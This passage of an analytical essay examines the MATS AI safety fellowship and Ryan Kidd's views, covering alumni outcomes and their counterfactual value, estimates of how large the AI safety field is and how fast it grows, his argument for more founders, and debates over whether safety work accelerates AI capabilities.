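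The fellows' research is better evidence. MATS found that 75 percent of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension published results, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. By September 2026, fellows had produced more than 220 research publications with over 19,000 citations in total, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Their h-index was 59, meaning 59 of the publications had at least 59 citations each.

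In a reply about the summer 2023 cohort, MATS staff said the top one to five fellows plausibly produced most of the cohort's impact, and that it takes 3 to 12 months after a program to judge impact. Among MATS alumni, Marius Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland went on to run Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training. Others joined existing teams, such as Nina Panickssery at Anthropic and Joseph Bloom at the British government's AI Security Institute.

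### Where alumni work

MATS has given three main figures for how many alumni stay in the field:

| Date | Share | Of whom | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | 78% | 72 survey respondents from the first four programs | Jobs, internships and independent research in alignment |
| January 2026 | 80% | 446 fellows, according to Kidd | "Permanent jobs" in AI safety, including independent research on grants |
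| September 2026 | 75% | Alumni, number not given | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |

The 2024 figure has the clearest basis. MATS surveyed alumni about their current work, and 46 percent responded. Of those, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or control, and 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4 percent, worked on making AI more capable. These figures imply about 157 alumni in all, about 56 of whom said they worked in alignment. Depending on what those who didn't respond were doing, the true share could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 percent. Alumni working in alignment were probably more likely to respond, so the top of that range seems unlikely.

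Kidd's 80 percent figure is weaker than it sounds. He described the jobs as permanent, but then explained that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants, including from Coefficient Giving, which is also MATS's main funder. They are doing real AI safety work, but their grants can run out.

The drop to 75 percent by September doesn't show that alumni were leaving, because Kidd's figure covered people who had "gone on to" jobs in safety, while the later one covers people working in safety now. The group had also grown, and recent fellows have had less time to find work.

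### What would have happened without MATS

None of these figures shows how many people work in AI safety because of MATS. The program selects people who are already skilled and interested, and many of them would have entered the field another way. In the 2024 survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without any stipend. Fellows in the summer program mentioned above could select more than one answer for what they might have done otherwise, and 50 percent chose independent research, 46 percent chose studying on their own, and 41 percent chose a job at a tech company.

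A fellow who would never have got a safety job without MATS still adds less than a whole researcher to the field if the employer would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. In a 2025 survey, alumni described how MATS had helped them. The respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, according to the unsigned analysis of the survey. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often, 32 times, but they also mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Unlike better skills, a good reference doesn't make someone a better researcher. It may mostly affect which of several capable people gets the job, though it also saves employers time in choosing.

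Kidd says MATS aims mainly to get people into safety careers sooner, and that it need not be the only reason they get there. He argues that strong applicants would take a better offer if they had one. Among alumni with publications, 78 percent told MATS that their work possibly or probably would not have happened without the program. Hobbhahn has said Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders can judge this better than most, since they know where they met their colleagues. Still, people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and "possibly" can cover a wide range of probabilities.

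In 2026, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum urged MATS to run a randomized trial in which it would admit some of a group of similarly good applicants by lottery and follow everyone's careers. Kidd asked what MATS would gain from learning the answer 6 to 18 months later. He thought the trial might show how fellowships compare with other ways of spending money on AI safety, and might help MATS staff, including himself, find more useful work.

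He objected that admitting even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time. He expects AGI within a few years and thinks every cohort counts. Those mentors are volunteers, and MATS can't make them take people they don't want. The results that matter most, such as new organizations and leading roles, also take a long time to appear.

The objection about mentors is the most serious, but a lottery among candidates whom a mentor rates about equally would largely answer it. Cohort size is also a problem, because a trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 150 people in each group to detect a rise from 60 to 75 percent in the share working in safety. The largest cohort so far had about 120 places.

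Even without a lottery, MATS could learn something about its effect on fellows' careers by comparing the last people it admitted with those who just missed out. The two groups should be similar, and many of their later jobs are public. Since summer 2026 mentors have produced ranked lists with waitlists, which would make the near misses easy to find. MATS would learn little this way about the few outstanding fellows who may matter most, since they were well above the cutoff, but they are also the most likely to have succeeded without the program.

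Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. He would like to see an independent evaluator for AI safety and would fund one himself if not for the conflict of interest. He also suggests having experts assess fellows' final research and building a database that tracks the careers of everyone in the field. The database would be most useful if it included the people MATS turned down.

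## How fast the field should grow, and why Kidd wants more founders

Estimates of how many people work on AI safety differ by a factor of roughly two to four. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as governance, policy and advocacy. His 2022 count was 400. Kidd shared data on organizations for the 2025 count, but has since put the field at 2,000 to 4,000.

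Growth explains little of the gap, since a field of 1,100 people growing by 25 percent a year would have about 1,400 a year later. The rest probably comes from differences in whom they count. McAleese found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their safety staff from their websites. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 McAleese listed. The reader also said the list missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who study safety outside safety organizations. Someone at a Cambridge research center said McAleese had counted too many people there, since perhaps only a quarter of the 25 listed worked on risks from advanced AI.

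A count of everyone who does safety work, wherever they do it, could plausibly reach 2,000. But Kidd gave his range in passing in a forum comment and didn't say how he arrived at it, so it is hard to check.

### What a field 100 times larger would take

McAleese fitted curves to his data for 2010 to 2025 and found that the number of technical staff grew 21 percent a year and the number of other staff about 30 percent. Kidd uses 25 percent for the whole field. McAleese's own totals for 2022 and 2025 imply 40 percent a year, but his 2025 count may include organizations he had missed in 2022.

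In November 2025 Kidd wrote about what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That period ends in late 2033, the year he gives as his central estimate for AGI. Starting from McAleese's 1,100, the arithmetic is:

| Growth per year | Size after eight years | People |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 times | 6,600 |
| 33% | 10 times | 11,000 |
| 78% | 100 times | 110,000 |

The low end of Kidd's range is close to the field's current growth rate. The high end is about the rate at which OpenAI grew between 2021 and 2025, from roughly 300 employees to 3,000, but OpenAI was one company with a product to sell.

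Interest is growing much faster than employment. In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025), Kidd reported that applications to MATS were rising by 70 percent a year and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two days later, he added that applications to BlueDot Impact were multiplying by 4.7 each year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the field probably grows more slowly than these applications because employers set a very high bar and perhaps because the field lacks founders.

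Applications are a poor measure of how many capable people are waiting for work, though. One person can apply to several programs, and the totals depend on how widely a program advertises. Kidd's post originally said that applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50 percent a year. He raised the figure to 120 percent after MATS held its first open call for mentors. MATS received 115 applications for summer 2025 and 275 for summer 2026, and the open call probably accounts for some of the increase.

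Kidd has also tried to work out how many people the field needs. In a short post collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, he borrowed two forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research seemed to think that AI systems which are plausibly safe could speed up AI research 30-fold, and Kidd assumed that every safety researcher would get the same boost. The researcher Tom Davidson expected less than three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. Kidd took those three years as the time available to align AGI. He then supposed that the job was as hard as the Apollo program, which took 90,000 engineers and scientists nine years, or 810,000 person-years. These assumptions give:

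- People needed = 810,000 ÷ (3 × 30) = 9,000

Buck Shlegeris liked the spirit of the calculation but found it "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought the two forecasts were inconsistent with each other and saw no good reason to measure alignment against Apollo. The result depends heavily on which project is used for comparison. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and ran for 13 years, so it took at most 39,000 person-years. With that figure, Kidd's formula gives about 430 people, fewer than McAleese's count of technical staff in 2025.

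Garrett Baker, another commenter, pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence, just as nine pregnant women cannot make a baby in one month. A formula that treats all person-years as interchangeable will always imply that the field should add more people. Baker argued that if sequential research is what limits progress, the field should give up some growth to attract researchers who are unusually good at it.

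In a May 2023 memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd argued that if AGI was close, the existing teams might not have time to work through the problem step by step, so the field should pursue more lines of research at the same time. This makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, but it can't shorten an approach whose steps depend on one another.

### The case for founders

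The memo also explains why Kidd wants more organizations as well as bigger ones. He thought alignment organizations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research loses its focus. A shortage of research leads limited the number of parallel efforts. Engineers and junior contributors were fairly easy to train or hire, but a lead had to understand a particular danger from AI, have a plan for reducing it, and change the plan when the technology changed.

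Kidd said, for example, that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. His other example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old alignment nonprofit that had frozen hiring for a long time but immediately hired five people when a MATS alumnus joined to lead a team.

*There should be more AI safety orgs*, by a founder of Apollo Research, similarly argues from experience that a lot of talent is going unused because existing organizations don't grow fast enough to absorb it. The founder admits to bias, having just started an organization.

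In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that a founder can create jobs for many researchers, but that the field steers talented people away from founding. Research brings more status, often better pay, and easier access to offices and advisers. Many of the best-known founders, such as Shlegeris and Marius Hobbhahn, are also researchers, which Kidd took as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building institutions. People who worry about AI catastrophe also tend to be skeptical and cautious, while starting a company requires a willingness to take risks. Some funders have also deliberately slowed the growth of young organizations.

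His remedies are mostly about attention and money:

- Podcasts and career advisers should feature founders and treat founding as a career path.
- Funders should invite proposals for new organizations, with examples of what they want.
- Shared offices and training programs should introduce aspiring founders to advisers, investors and one another.

Kidd called the post a collection of "hot takes" with less evidence than he would like, and he credited ChatGPT as coauthor. He also declared a conflict of interest as a founder and field-builder. The conflict is slightly broader, because the post recommends two incubators he has ties to. He began advising Halcyon Futures in 2025 and joined the board of Catalyze Impact in 2026.

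The claim about pay is only partly convincing. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might earn around $350,000, far more than many nonprofits offer. But this gap between companies and nonprofits draws researchers out of nonprofits as much as it discourages founders. His complaint about funders is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 advice that organizations stay small, unless he mainly wants funders to support more of them.

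### Whether new organizations are the answer

Oliver Habryka agreed that more people should found organizations but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He wrote that anyone who simply wants a bigger field can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, since they "can consume tons of talent". Kidd doubted that a great founder would do more for the field's growth by joining one of these organizations than by starting a new one.

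Kidd's figures partly support Habryka. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and FAR.AI was doubling, both much faster than the field as a whole. They can't keep that up without more managers, but a new organization needs experienced leaders too. If its founder was already supervising a team elsewhere, some of the jobs it creates only replace jobs the old team could have offered. New organizations add the most when they bring in leaders nobody else was using, such as the researcher who joined MIRI.

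In their dispute over rejected applicants, Habryka compared the threat to the field's standards to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades. Kidd agreed that the pressure on universities was undesirable but said it hadn't ruined them, and he thought AI safety was far from that point.

Neel Nanda objected to encouraging beginners to found organizations. He wrote that a founder has to keep making hard judgments without a mentor and may get no clear sign when those judgments are wrong. He thought most attempts to found organizations for mechanistic interpretability, his own specialty, were doomed. He was happy for someone with little safety experience to found an organization with a partner who had plenty, but he struggled to think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced founder. He also thought founding already carried fairly high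 status, at least for people who seemed to be making progress.

Kidd replied that when MATS first approached Nanda as a mentor, Nanda had written relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience, yet he has since become one of the field's most influential mentors. Kidd thinks people learn to found organizations best by doing it, and that a healthy ecosystem will produce many small startups that fail. He agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but thought that advocacy, products and field-building could suit founders without research skills.

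Another commenter answered that an advocate has to know what to advocate for, and that someone who doesn't understand the field shouldn't be building it. Kidd conceded that experienced field-builders had probably founded the best training programs, though he suspected the bar was "surprisingly low". By the end, he and Nanda agreed more than the post had suggested. Both want experienced people running research organizations, and they still disagree mostly about how much to encourage everyone else.

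Habryka's deeper worry was that a bad AI safety nonprofit can survive as long as funders like it, whereas a bad startup usually runs out of customers. Founders therefore need their own understanding of the problem to tell whether they are helping, and he thought they should demonstrate that understanding by writing publicly. He expected many founders without it to drift into selling AI companies simulated tasks for training their models, with some loose connection to safety.

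Kidd knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Another commenter thought some of these training tasks would do more good than harm, for example by making models lie less. Kidd also named seven newer organizations that Halcyon had helped launch. Habryka was a lot more pessimistic about them and offered another bet, to be judged in five years by a small panel of trusted outsiders. It's hard to tell from Kidd's count of 150 how many of the organizations are any good.

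MATS has acted on Kidd's argument and now has a track for people who want to found organizations. He did not include it among the tracks he described to The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026. Founders who came through the track have had at most a few months to show results.

Kidd also has a budget to award at his own discretion through Manifund. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a program founded in 2022 that supports unusual approaches to understanding AI. He said some of its research had a low chance of paying off but might be critical in the worst cases, for instance if AI systems turn out to be no help with alignment research. The program still runs, now as Principles of Intelligence, and Kidd said in January 2026 that Coefficient Giving had funded it too. His grant played too small a part to deserve much credit for the program's survival. It also went to an existing organization, so it fits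 his wish for a varied research portfolio better than his call for founders.

He has acted on that call partly by publishing project ideas and waiting for someone to take them up. He later noted that many of the projects now existed. For example, he had wanted an organization that would recruit cybersecurity researchers, and Palisade Research came fairly close. He dropped his idea for an alignment hub in New York after hearing from the professor it would have supported.

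### Worries about a mass movement

According to Kidd, an influential 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. He thinks this helped make funders wary, while the leading AI companies kept growing two- to threefold a year. In a May 2023 post, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, MATS responded to criticisms that programs like its own train more people than the field can employ, send some of them into work that makes AI more powerful, and fill the field with newcomers who are naive or too deferential.

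MATS called these concerns "real and important". But in November 2025, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about diluting quality. He expected a larger field to do more good overall, even if the average researcher got worse.

On jobs, MATS said in 2023 that three alumni had already started teams or organizations that were hiring. It expected more funders to arrive, and it counted people who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment work or gained skills for a later safety job. These arguments were reasonable when cohorts were small, but they are less reassuring now that research fellowships expect to train as many people in a year as Kidd's low estimate for the size of the whole field.

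To stop fellows from deferring to their mentors, MATS required each one to write a research plan a month into the program, explaining what danger the project addressed and how the work would reduce it. It also invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups.

MATS's safeguards against helping AI companies relied heavily on attracting the right applicants. The program advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety groups, expected applicants to know the material of an introductory safety course, and paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd has defended the low stipend on the grounds that people who accept a pay cut show they care about the work, though it also favors people who can afford the cut.

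The stipend remains low. MATS cut it from $50 an hour to $40 before the summer 2023 program, then to $30 after 85 percent of alumni surveyed said they would accept that rate. MATS now pays $1,250 a week, or about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. The other two safeguards have weakened. MATS has sponsored podcasts and NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference where many attendees work on making AI more capable. A fellow who took part in both 2023 and 2025 remembered a required introductory course only in 2023.

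MATS also argued that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway, and that one additional typical fellow in safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful. It said that safety had more easy problems left to solve, while much capabilities research was "pointless stuff like image generation". Even if a cohort produced up to five capabilities researchers, MATS argued, the good done by the other fellows would far outweigh the harm.

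In a later forum comment about "our alumni", someone apparently at MATS raised the exchange rate to about 100, but said 10 was also reasonable. None of these figures comes from data. The argument also assumes that harm depends mostly on how many people take capabilities jobs, but one very good researcher might matter more than a hundred ordinary ones.

### When safety work speeds up AI

In a comment on Kidd's post about founders, someone who had helped MIRI with recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020 described how such efforts can go wrong. The recruiter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later, that person quit a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing that work when the comment was written. The recruiter guessed that the workshops had done more good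 than harm, but warned that organizers who change many careers with little contact can't see where most of those careers lead.

Kidd said he shared the fear. He estimated that only about 2 percent of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. In the same reply, he wrote that 27 percent worked at "frontier labs", the companies that build the most advanced AI. The recruiter said they would be very alarmed by this figure in Kidd's position. Kidd then corrected himself, saying that 27 percent of the alumni working in AI safety did so at for-profit companies of any kind. Since about 80 percent of alumni worked in safety, this came to 22 percent of all alumni.

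The corrected number is much less alarming, although some people think safety jobs at AI companies are harmful because they make the companies look responsible. Kidd disagrees on balance but called it a valid concern. The 2 percent may also understate how many alumni work on capabilities, because it covers only leading companies. According to the comment about "our alumni", those in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one, so if 80 percent work in safety, about 10 percent would work in capabilities.

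Kidd accepts that some of the people AI safety attracts will end up doing counterproductive work, because he thinks the field has to get much bigger to have a chance of solving alignment in time. Jeremy Gillen thinks the benefits of recruitment are overrated because newcomers easily slip from the real problem to an easier but useless one. He thinks founders of new organizations are especially prone to this.

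Counting jobs also misses any help that safety researchers give AI companies while doing the work MATS trained them to do. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers developed it to steer models toward what people want, but it also made the models useful enough to sell. That brought in money and competitors and helped set off the boom that followed ChatGPT.

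Kidd was evenly split on whether RLHF had sped up AI unnecessarily. He thought someone else would have developed it before long, and that the safety field was so small at the time that it would have done little research with an extra year or two. The boom also brought many people into AI safety, and stronger models made new experiments possible. This defense relies on guesses about what would have happened without RLHF, and Kidd said he would like to see a simulation of it.

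Kidd could imagine safety work not advancing capabilities before the final system was ready only if a completely trusted team with enormous resources worked in secret, which he thought would be very hard to do. He expected market pressure to produce AGI eventually, so he wanted safer systems that perform well enough for customers to choose them. He called the current race between AI companies reckless and thought that slowing it down was ultimately a job for governments.

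If all safety work advances capabilities to some extent, a project's value depends on how much it reduces the danger compared with how much it advances capabilities. Kidd acknowledged that some research might advance capabilities unnecessarily, and said that interpretability researchers could do excellent work without the newest models. When the host asked how MATS weighs this in choosing mentors and research, Kidd didn't describe a test.
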